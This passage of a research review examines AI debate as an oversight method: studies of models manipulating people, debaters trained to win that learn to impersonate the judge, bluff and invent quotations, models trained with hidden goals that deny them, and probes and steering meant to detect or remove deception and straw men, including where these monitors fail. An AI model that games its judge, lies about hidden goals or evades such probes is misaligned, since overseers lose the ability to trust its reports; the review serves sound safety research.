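In a larger Google DeepMind study of manipulation, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, while others read cards on the same subject. The model always had a hidden goal of arguing for one option, and in some conversations it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics.

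In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had those instructions and 8.8% when it did not, but people's beliefs changed about as often in both conditions. The instructions had a larger effect in the investment task, where they strengthened more people's existing preferences, and in the health task, where they reversed more people's preferences.

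The researchers also found that, in the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief toward the position the model argued for, while maligning other people and creating doubt about the participant's surroundings correlated with more. These correlations are tentative, because the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons and revised the results after finding an error in their data filtering. The model may also have used fear and guilt mainly when people were already resisting.

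In the grading experiment by Hwang and colleagues, appeals to pity raised the average mark for wrong answers in only 7 of 24 combinations. But their example of such an appeal includes an admission that the solution may have limitations, and a judge might reasonably take marks off for that. None of these three studies involved an opponent, and together they give only weak evidence that emotional framing would win debates.

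### What do debaters learn when training rewards winning?

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which manipulations to use. In training, a debater would have to discover them, and training would reinforce those that earned a reward. Even the small biases in the grading experiment could then matter, because training can exploit any consistent advantage.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in August 2026, in the mathematics debates described earlier. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both solver and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained the same model without a critic, and also with an automatic answer checker in place of the judge.

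| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic answer checker | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with known answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Two percentage points is a modest gain, and Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to the finding that, after its peak, accuracy held steady with a critic but fell without one as training went on. In real use, nobody has the correct answers, so developers would not know when to stop training, and a method that stays near its peak is much safer.

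Accuracy fell without a critic because the solver learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and its verdicts matched the correct answers less and less. With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts but did not develop the same habits, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

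The critic also exploited the judge, using the long critiques mentioned earlier. Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words kept the game balanced but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. At 150 words, the critic started using bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, though the solver's accuracy did not suffer. Kenton and colleagues think players will learn to manipulate the judge during debate training unless developers restrict them.

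Verbosity also had the largest estimated effect of any manipulation in the Brown experiment, though not by a statistically reliable margin. It is not one of the three vices this report mainly covers, and developers can limit it by counting words, without looking at a model's activations.

Even with a word limit, the critic learned both good and bad habits. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, which often persuaded the judge. It also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it seldom did. Critics instructed to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions ended up behaving just like those instructed to attack, because training rewarded them only for defeating the solver.

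The critic behaved much worse when the judge was less able to check its claims. In one set of runs, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. An invented quotation is a crude straw man, so a critic can learn to misrepresent its opponent without being asked if doing so convinces the judge.

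Letting the solver reply to the critique helped a good deal. The weakened judge focused more on the mathematics, and the solver's accuracy nearly matched what it had reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The solver also started using capital letters and making accusations against the critic. Still, this is evidence that a real chance to respond limits the damage from unfair arguments. The Brown experiment could not show this because its opponents' speeches were fixed.

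The team also used the correct answers to train two critics, one to classify solutions as right or wrong and the other to convince the judge of the right verdict. The first learned to classify accurately, but the second improved only slowly, so being able to identify a wrong solution is evidently not enough to win the argument honestly. The second critic may have struggled because the judge was hard to sway or because its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

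Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge and got less reassuring results. The solver became more accurate, but the critics learned to win with spurious critiques, and manipulation of the judge grew worse during training.

Several differences between the two studies might explain this. Wells and colleagues used easier problems and a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of them before training. They also limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens. The Google DeepMind team used harder problems and a more capable model, which left the critic plenty of real mistakes to find. Perhaps a critic facing a solver that is nearly always right can win only by inventing faults. If so, the incentive to argue unfairly would grow as solvers improve, unless the rules also reward a critic for conceding.

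### Human and model judges

Whether unfair arguments succeed also depends on who is judging. Early experiments on debate gave mixed results for both people and models. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped people answer questions about a text they could not see when skilled humans debated, but not when GPT-4 did. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same kind of setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive increased the benefit, so persuasiveness can favour the side that is right.

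Other studies from 2024 had mixed results. An earlier Google DeepMind study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that when debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that training debaters against copies of themselves made judges more accurate.

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues compared people and models as judges of the same kind of debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about lesser-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between two statements before and after the debate.

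| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so the improvement seems to depend on having someone argue the other side. Carro and colleagues did not measure how fairly the debaters argued, so their results cannot show whether unfair arguments caused the models' mistakes.

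The contrast between people and models is also weaker than it looks. The researchers balanced the human group so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, which left people far more room to improve than models that were already 85% or 90% correct. The human percentages represent 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. That is a real improvement, but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing.

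To put the models in a similar position, the researchers instructed them to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic, so they began at about 50% accuracy. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1% and GPT-4o to 60.9%, both significant gains, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. Some model judges can therefore learn from a debate when they start with room to improve.

The average for Claude Sonnet 4 combines two opposite changes. After a debate, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when its instructions contained the true belief, and fell from 13% to 8% when they contained the false one. Human judges with a false belief had no instructions to keep it. A model with such instructions may keep its answer because it is following them, however good or fair the opposing arguments are.

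## Can a model's activations show that it is arguing unfairly?

Some judges fail to discount unfair arguments, so it would help to detect these arguments while a debater is writing them. Researchers have built probes that detect persuasive appeals and others that detect lies, and the best lie detectors now work well. But a probe can detect an emotional appeal without showing whether the facts warrant it, and a lie detector can miss a speech that misleads with true statements.

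### Probes for persuasive appeals

The closest experiment used ordinary persuasive conversations, not debates. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained a probe to sort messages into appeals to logic, emotion and credibility. It read activations from a late layer of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. Unlike the yes-or-no probe described earlier, it computes a score for each class and converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

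P(class k) = exp(wₖ·h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 for each class. The researchers then applied their probes to another set of model-written conversations and to real ones in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity. They lacked reliable labels for the charity conversations, because GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only weakly on which appeal a message used (kappa 0.33).

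They therefore averaged the probe's probabilities over all the conversations at each turn and measured how far this mix of appeals was from the mix reported by GPT-4.1-Nano. At most turns, the probe's mix was closer to GPT-4.1-Nano's than the mix Llama gave when asked directly. Credibility was the most common appeal in both the probe's and GPT-4.1-Nano's results, as the people who collected the conversations had also found.

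This test is lenient because a probe can match an average without classifying any single message correctly. Suppose half the messages at some turn appeal to credibility and half to emotion. A probe that swapped the two labels on every message would still produce the correct half-and-half split.

The probes gave mixed results on the individual conversations that the researchers examined. In one, the credibility score peaked at three turns where the persuader appealed to credibility, but it was also fairly high in the first ten turns, which contained no clear appeal to credibility. The score from another probe, which measured whether the persuasion was working, dropped when someone refused to donate, then rose again at "Have a nice day!"

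Even a perfect version of this probe would not separate fair arguments from unfair ones. Its emotional class includes truthful accounts of harm as well as exaggerations, and a straw man could easily fall into the logical class because it has the form of a rebuttal.

### Recognising a tactic or intending to use it

Llama only read these conversations, which were written by GPT-4o, other models and people, and the probe measured how Llama represented them. Jaipersaud and colleagues did this for convenience and expect the method to be most useful on a model that is doing the persuading. Their results are evidence that a model can recognise an appeal in text it reads, but not that it represents its own tactics while using them or chooses a tactic because the tactic is misleading.

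The difference between recognising a straw man and using one matters in a debate because a debater has to recognise a straw man to object to it. If one side says, "My opponent is attacking a position I never took", a probe that detects recognition might flag the debater exposing the unfair argument.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the problem of intent with a program that flips two coins. One coin determines whether the program trades on inside information, and the other determines whether it discloses doing so. A quarter of the time it trades and hides the trade, but the effect on the listener has no influence on whether it does so.

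Shkolnikov's remedy is to vary what the model gains by misleading. For example, a model can protect its profits by denying an illegal trade it made, but it gains nothing by confessing to one it didn't make. If it favours only the profitable falsehood, the profit probably contributes to its choice. In a debate, researchers could give a model a fact that damages its case and vary whether the judge already knows it. If the model left the fact out mainly when the judge didn't know it, that would suggest the omission depends on what the judge will believe.

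A debater can mislead a judge without intending to, but intent matters here because activations might reveal it even if the text doesn't. If a model misreads its opponent's position and therefore distorts it, its activations may contain the misreading but nothing that marks the reply as unfair.

Deception may have no single internal sign. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes an easy case, in which a feature is active whenever the model deceives, and a hard case, in which the model is a giant table of stored responses. The table could return a deceptive answer without any internal state that distinguished it from an honest one. Real language models are not lookup tables, but they may plan less when using a stock debating phrase than when constructing an elaborate deception, which would leave less for a probe to detect.

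### What deception probes can detect

Probes for deception come closer to detecting intent, because researchers often train them to distinguish a model told to be honest from the same model told to deceive. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested such probes on deceptive and non-deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% in those with more than 7 billion, and over 90% in versions that reason before answering.

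They also looked for more directions by repeatedly removing the ones they had already found. Depending on the model, they found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that carried information about deception. A probe that relies on one of them may therefore miss deception that shows up mainly in the others.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied how the training instructions affect a probe. They placed the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after one to be deceptive, and ignored the last few tokens so that the probe could not detect whether the statement was true. Because the statement was identical in both cases, the probe had to learn how the instruction changed the activations. The method is promising for debate because it does not depend on the model saying anything false.

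Performance varied widely across ten datasets of deceptive behaviour in Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model.

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best of the probes for specific kinds of deception, chosen for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is inflated because the researchers chose the probes using the test results. When they instead chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, it ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. The wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variation among 2,000 probes, while the choice of facts explained less than 3%.

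Three of the 16 kinds of deception (partial truth, concealment and evasion) resemble the selective use of evidence. But the evidence that each kind has its own signal is modest. On test sets written for each kind, the matching probe was among the top three in only 8 of 16 cases, and the scores for partial truth tended to rise and fall with those for overt lies.

One of the standard probe's false alarms would be a serious problem in debate. The researchers told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe for overt lies correctly did not flag it. The standard probe may have been responding to the role, in which a lie was the expected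 answer. A debater with an assigned side is always in a similar role, so such a probe might flag both sides throughout the debate.

The strongest results so far come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They collected 163,016 transcripts, labelled each by whether the model had asserted something it believed to be false, and trained probes on models as large as Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. Some of the probes combined information from several layers and many tokens.

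One way to monitor an AI agent is to add a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compare the probe's score when the answer is filled in as "Yes" with its score for "No". The best probe tested this way reached an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. On the largest Qwen model, with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than Kimi K3 did by reading the agent's transcript.

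In another test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one had it. A reader could not tell from the text which was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials, so activations can contain information about honesty that is missing from the text.

In the same work, Hollinsworth and colleagues had trained the lying model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and to deny doing so. When the system told the model that the user was on the free plan, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. They suggest that in this role the model may not "believe" it has the goal of promoting the company. If a debater similarly comes to accept its assigned side for the length of a debate, a lie detector might not flag its false claims.

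### Familiar and new kinds of lie

A detector trained on one kind of lie often does worse on another. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with 13 models they had trained to hide a belief or behaviour. They checked that the models held the hidden beliefs. For example, one model had learned to treat the user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When it translated the user's words into French, it used feminine forms, which suggests that its denials were lies.

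The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. One probe scored 0.85 on ordinary models instructed to lie, but only 0.52 on the models with trained-in lies. A second probe, which read the model's answer to the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A judge that could read the models' private reasoning scored 0.82, but that figure is partly an artefact, because the researchers kept only examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning.

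Some of the failure came from the thresholds. The first probe's AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell less sharply, from 0.91 to 0.75. Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration error in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' original 2025 study of this kind of probe. That study reported catching at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but the corrected figure is 73%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results with probes on eight kinds of model, seven of them the same as before and one their own. AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that hid its ability in mathematics. So the earlier probes had missed signals that more flexible probes, trained on more varied data, could detect.

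More flexible lie detectors are not always better. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study with Anthropic, trained whole models to classify whether their own statements were lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking a model without this training. Generalization seemed to depend on surface similarity between the kinds of lie. Training on false claims of being unable to do one task helped detect deliberate underperformance at chess, but training on factual lies did not help detect lies told while playing a role.

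Similarly, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found that a direction representing correct answers to science questions did not transfer to questions about common misconceptions. They compared the directions for different kinds of question in three small models, and in two of them the directions were almost at right angles.

A probe for unfair arguments therefore needs to be tested on new kinds of unfairness as well as new topics. A probe trained on debaters who exaggerate their opponent's claim might fail on debaters who attack only the opponent's weakest point.

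### Misleading with true statements

A lie detector can miss an unfair argument even when it works as intended. Hollinsworth and colleagues break a reply into the statements it asserts and count the reply as a falsehood if the model believes at least one of them is false. In the warehouse example, the prosecutor who leaves out that the pass was missing believes every statement in the reply, so a lie detector should label it "honest".

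Hollinsworth and colleagues say that they do not aim to detect statements that are true but misleading, and Hopkins and colleagues point out that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. Hopkins and colleagues include omissions and half-truths in their written definition of lying, but they counted an answer as a lie only if it contradicted a belief that the model had stated when it was under no pressure. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, described omission and distorted reporting as "still off the map".

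*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation in AI agents. It reports an AUROC of 0.979 for falsification and 0.943 for all three together. Most of the deceptive examples were falsification, so the combined score is weak evidence that the probes detect concealment. The probes read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as it processed transcripts written by Gemini, so these results also concern how a model recognises deception in text it is given.

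Existing lie detectors may be more useful against straw men. "The defence wants you to ignore all camera evidence" is a false statement about what the defence said, and a debater that has understood its opponent should know that. Researchers could use the follow-up method from Hollinsworth and colleagues and ask the debater, "Did you describe your opponent's position accurately?" This would work less well if the debater only implied the distortion, for instance with a rhetorical question.

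### What else might a probe be reading?

A probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies the property it is meant to detect. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe to distinguish three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B, using a different dataset for each kind, and it was right every time. The researchers then removed from the activations everything they could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as guessing.

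The experiment's design cannot establish the paper's conclusion that the probe had detected only the format of the tasks. Each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset, so removing all information about the dataset also removed all information about the kind of reasoning. A probe that had detected real differences in reasoning would also have failed after this removal. Researchers would face the same problem if they took straw men from a collection of fallacies and fair replies from ordinary debates.

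Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, controlled for wording more directly. In one part of a standard lie-detection benchmark, nearly all the lies are false claims not to know something, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. The researchers therefore selected replies by Llama-3.3-70B that consisted only of the sentence "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

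The three main directions built by having the model play deceptive and honest characters scored between 0.71 and 0.72 on the identical sentences. Random directions also beat guessing, scoring as high as 0.733 on the same data, perhaps because the honest and dishonest replies followed different questions. A direction built from the difference between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer scored 0.793. It also beat random directions on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, for which there were only 34 lies.

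### Do activations add anything to the text?

Reading the conversation detects many lies nearly as well as reading the activations. EleutherAI's best text-only method in the contest used a small model as a judge and had an average AUROC of 0.926. Adding information from inside the suspect model raised this to 0.945. The group also tested five linear probes on a wider range of datasets, and each gave honest replies higher deception scores than dishonest ones on at least one dataset.

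The contest probably favoured text-only methods, because a judge could check many of the lies against its own knowledge. In an EleutherAI test with 120 trivia questions, the suspect model always gave the same reply, that it did not know the answer. Three judges still distinguished lies from honest replies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by estimating which questions a model could probably answer. A judge cannot rely on general knowledge in this way when the debate is about a document it has not seen.

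Asking a model whether its answer was untruthful can also work well. On the eight models with hidden goals or beliefs, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probability that a model would admit to an untruthful answer with the probability that it would deny one. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same as their probe's 0.908. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B could identify its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without special training. But neither study tested models that had learned to win debates, and a debater rewarded for winning might also learn to deny that it argued unfairly.

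Probes may still be worth using because they need little computation. Once a system has saved the activations, a linear probe needs only a few calculations per turn, while a text-based monitor has to run another model over the transcript. But only a comparison with a good text-based monitor can show whether a probe also detects unfair arguments more often.

### What would each probe have to represent?

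A linear probe can detect a straw man only if the debating model has already compared its opponent's words with its own version of them and stored the result in its activations, because the probe cannot make that comparison itself. The model may do this when it deliberately replaces its opponent's claim with one that is easier to refute, because it has to keep track of both versions.

Emotional wording is easy to see in the text and should also be easy to read from activations. But a probe for emotional framing would also need to detect how far the wording goes beyond what the facts warrant. A probe trained on emotional and neutral passages will probably learn only the wording, and would then flag an accurate description of the guard's injuries.

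Selective evidence is the hardest of the three to detect because the important fact does not appear in the speech. The model would have to represent the omitted fact, represent that this fact undermines the evidence being presented, and represent that it is leaving the fact out. It may do none of this if, for example, it scans a long file for helpful facts and never connects the pass record with the report that the pass was missing. Even if it does make the connection, activations from partway through the speech may not reveal the omission, because an honest prosecutor who is about to mention the missing pass may also represent that fact while describing the door record. It would be better to probe the activations at the end of the speech, when it is clear what the debater has left out.

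Yet activations could also be most useful for detecting selective evidence, since a judge who has not seen the file cannot detect the omission. Researchers could test this by keeping the prosecutor's speech identical and changing only what the model has read. In one version, the file contains the report of the missing pass. In another, it contains a harmless report about a missing umbrella. In a third, the pass is also missing, but both sides have already discussed it. A useful probe would flag only the first version. If it also flagged the third, it would be detecting the damaging fact rather than its omission.

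### How to test a straw-man probe

A sound test starts with examples in which neither the reply nor the opponent's statement gives away the label. The clock dispute can supply a set of four:

| What the defence said | Reply: "Then no clock could ever prove anything." | Reply: "The defence doubts only the camera's clock, so the alarm time stands." |
|---|---|---|
| "Any clock might be wrong, so none of these times proves anything." | Fair (a reductio) | Straw man |
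| "The camera's clock may be ten minutes out, but the alarm's is accurate." | Straw man | Fair |

Each statement by the defence appears twice, once with a fair reply and once with a straw man. Each reply also appears twice, once where it is fair and once where it is a straw man. The set also includes a legitimate reductio ad absurdum, which a weak probe might misclassify as a straw man because both sound extreme.

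A classifier that simply adds up clues from the two passages cannot solve this. Suppose it gives the defence's statements the scores d₁ and d₂ and the replies the scores r₁ and r₂, and calls a pair fair if the total is above a threshold t. To get all four right it needs

d₁ + r₁ > t and d₂ + r₂ > t for the fair pairs, and

d₁ + r₂ < t and d₂ + r₁ < t for the straw men.

Adding the first two conditions gives d₁ + d₂ + r₁ + r₂ > 2t, while adding the other two gives d₁ + d₂ + r₁ + r₂ < 2t, so the four conditions can't all hold. A linear probe that succeeds on such sets must therefore be using something the model computed from the two passages together.

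Researchers would need hundreds of these sets on many topics. They should keep the four examples in each set together, in either the training data or the test data, and test on topics the probe was not trained on. One form of straw man, such as treating the opponent's weakest argument as the whole case, should appear only in the test data. The fair examples should include blunt rebuttals and complaints about real straw men.

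The main comparison is between the probe and a text-only classifier that reads the whole exchange and trains on the same examples. The classifier should be a capable language model, because one that only counts words would fail by design and make the probe look good. Two other useful comparisons are random directions, which Al Zami and colleagues used, and the debater's own answer when asked whether it described its opponent accurately. Researchers should also check whether combining the probe with the text classifier catches more straw men than the text classifier alone.

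The test so far covers only whether the model recognises straw men that someone else has written. In a second stage, the model would write its own replies in debates. People who had not seen the probe's scores would label the replies, and the researchers would apply the same probe and threshold without further training. The probe might do worse on the model's own replies, although Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes almost entirely on text from other models and still detected deception in the models they monitored.

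The second stage needs many straw men. If a probe catches 80 out of 100, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish the probe from a text classifier that catches 75.

### How many alarms would be correct?

A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms if unfair turns are rare. Suppose 10% of turns in a set of debates are unfair, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of fair turns. Out of 1,000 turns:

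| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair turns | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Fair turns | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 alarms are correct, or about 47%. In general, if u is the share of turns that are unfair, c the share of unfair turns that the detector catches and f the share of fair turns that it flags,

share of alarms that are correct = uc / (uc + (1 − u)f)

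This detector would have an AUROC of about 0.93, which would look very good in a paper, if the scores for fair and unfair turns both follow bell curves of the same width. Assuming that 10% of turns are unfair is plausible because that is close to the 8.8% rate of uninstructed manipulation in Google DeepMind's policy conversations.

If the detector still caught 80% of unfair turns but flagged only 2% of fair ones, about 82% of its alarms would be correct. In practice, a stricter threshold also misses more unfair turns. *AgentDecept*'s falsification probe caught 57% of deceptive transcripts when its threshold was set for 2% false alarms, but only 19% when it was set for 1%. If the same rates applied to debate turns, about 76% of alarms would be correct at the first threshold and 68% at the second, because the stricter setting removes half of the false alarms but loses two-thirds of the correct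 ones. Debates might produce more false alarms, since the study set its thresholds on neutral turns and not on heated but fair arguments.

False alarms also add up over a debate. If a detector flags 10% of fair turns and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one turn in 47% of six-turn debates in which both sides argue fairly throughout. With a 2% false-alarm rate, that falls to 11%.

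## Can steering remove straw men and other debating styles?

Steering might stop a debater from making an unfair argument, whereas a detector can only flag it. One study tried to steer a model away from straw men, but was less successful at removing them than any of the nine other debating styles it tested. The result is hard to interpret because the model had no opponent to misrepresent.

### Ten debating styles and no opponent

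Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, introduced K-Steering, a method for pushing a model towards or away from several styles at once. To test it, they had GPT-4o-mini write 978 debate questions in 19 subject areas, such as whether schools should abolish standardized tests. A model can answer each question in any of ten styles:

- reductio ad absurdum
- appeal to precedent
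- straw man reframing
- shifting the burden of proof
- analogy
- conceding a minor point and then pivoting
- empirical grounding
- moral framing
- refutation by distinction
- "circular anticipation", which means rebutting objections before anyone raises them

The researchers named this dataset DebateMix. Their appendix defines the straw-man style as "Oversimplify opponent's view to refute an easier version." This is a reasonable definition of the fallacy, but the examples are less convincing. The model receives a question and an instruction to use the style, but no speech from the other side, so it has to invent the view it attacks. Most of the examples are closer to what Aikin and Casey call hollow men, which are attacks on an argument that nobody in the dispute has made.

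Some of the straw-man examples may not distort the opposing view. In one, a reply to a question about whether parents should share childcare equally, the opposing view is described as treating parents as equals in childcare, with neither bearing the brunt, which is roughly what equal sharing means. A reply about corporate carbon footprints is a much better example because it accuses the other side of thinking corporations are "inherently evil". All four straw-man replies printed in the paper open with "Essentially, what you're saying is", a phrase recommended in the instruction.

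According to *K-Steering Core Concepts*, documentation from Martian, the company behind the method, the software adds a style's instruction to a question, generates a reply and stores the activations under that style's label. The label shows only what the model was told to do, and nobody checked which replies actually contained a straw man. Shen and colleagues were stricter, having annotators verify that each generated argument fit a written definition of its fallacy, which for the straw man meant distorting what the opponent intends.

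The DebateMix instructions also overlap. The instruction for circular anticipation is to frame counterarguments so that they are "easier to dismantle", which encourages straw men that are then labelled as circular anticipation. Since both styles may contain distortion, a classifier cannot use it to tell them apart and will probably learn to recognise typical phrases instead.

### Steering with a classifier's gradient

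K-Steering uses a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, that reads an activation a and gives each style a score called a logit. The researchers train it on the activation at the last token of each passage, then apply it at every token when they steer. They define a loss that is high when the activation looks like the unwanted styles and low when it looks like the wanted ones:

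L(a) = mean logit of styles to avoid − mean logit of styles to encourage

The gradient ∇L is the direction in which this loss rises fastest, so the method moves the activation the opposite way:

a′ = a − α∇L(a)

The number α sets the step size. The researchers can repeat the step several times, recalculating the gradient and shrinking α each time.

With a linear probe, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and the step would amount to ordinary steering with a fixed vector. A network with hidden layers lets the direction depend on the activation. Imagine that the straw-man logit is

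g(a) = max(0, a₁) + 2·max(0, a₂)

At (3, 1), both terms are active and the gradient is (1, 2), so a step away from the straw man with α = 0.5 leads to (2.5, 0). At (3, −1), only the a₁ term is active and the gradient is (1, 0), so the same size of α leads to (2.5, −1). A steering direction that changes with the starting point could be useful for a fallacy that takes several forms.

In the main evaluation, a separate classifier read the model's final layer. Using K-Steering to push Llama-3.2-3B towards a single debating style raised the classifier's probability for that style by 0.56 on average, compared with 0.02 for contrastive activation addition, the standard method that averages over many pairs of examples. However, when GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly the replies showed the style with the largest gap between the two methods, K-Steering scored 0.37 and contrastive activation addition 0.38.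 GPT-4o-mini and the classifier gave the same method the higher score in 10 of the 15 comparisons of this kind, which covered three models and included conversational tones as well as debating styles.

### Ablation and reflection

To remove a style without putting another in its place, K-Steering uses a different operation. It calculates the gradient v of the unwanted style's logit, then finds the part of the activation that lies along v:

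p = (a·v / v·v) v

Subtracting p once is the removal from the earlier worked example, usually called ablation. K-Steering subtracts it twice, which reflects the activation to the other side of a boundary through the origin:

ablation: a′ = a − p

reflection: a′ = a − 2p

Take a = (3, 1) and v = (1, 0). Then a·v = 3 and v·v = 1, so p = (3, 0). Ablation gives (0, 1) and reflection gives (−3, 1). Reflection preserves the activation's length, √10, while ablation shortens it to 1. The same arithmetic for an activation that starts on the other side gives a less welcome result:

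| Starting activation | After ablation | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (−3, 1) |
| (−3, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |

If a positive first number represents a straw man, (−3, 1) is already fair, and reflection pushes it towards a straw man. This is an inference from the formula, not a result that Oozeer and colleagues report. Because v appears twice in the numerator of p, replacing v with −v leaves p unchanged, so reflection reverses fair arguments as well as straw men.

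K-Steering recalculates v for every activation, so its direction is not fixed as in this example, but the problem remains. As long as the gradient stays constant over the step, the logit of the unwanted style changes by

v·(a′ − a) = −2(a·v)

The logit falls when a·v is positive and rises when it is negative.

In a debate where most turns are fair, the method would need a check before each reflection. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (Pham and Nguyen, 2024) checks each activation with a probe and reflects only those the probe classifies as undesirable. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* describes a similar rule for individual tokens.

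Adding a check may not make reflection useful. Pham and Nguyen's full method, which also uses a second network to decide how far to rotate each activation, raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 36.4% to 52.3%. Without that network, the method apparently only reflected activations, and accuracy was 35.9%.

### How well did removal work?

Oozeer and colleagues tested removing debating styles at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. They compared K-Steering's reflection with ablation of a difference-of-means direction and with deep causal transcoding, a label-free search for directions that strongly affect later layers. Higher scores are better.

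| Style removed | K-Steering | Difference of means | Deep causal transcoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation by distinction | 0.700 | 0.567 | 0.096 |
| Empirical grounding | 0.690 | 0.570 | 0.471 |
| Burden of proof shift | 0.684 | 0.413 | 0.364 |
| Reductio ad absurdum | 0.627 | 0.432 | 0.392 |
| Moral framing | 0.570 | 0.620 | 0.374 |
| Analogy | 0.551 | 0.451 | 0.179 |
| Appeal to precedent | 0.513 | 0.630 | 0.462 |
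| Circular anticipation | 0.504 | 0.468 | 0.631 |
| Concession and pivot | 0.338 | 0.486 | 0.322 |
| Straw man reframing | 0.100 | 0.254 | 0.144 |

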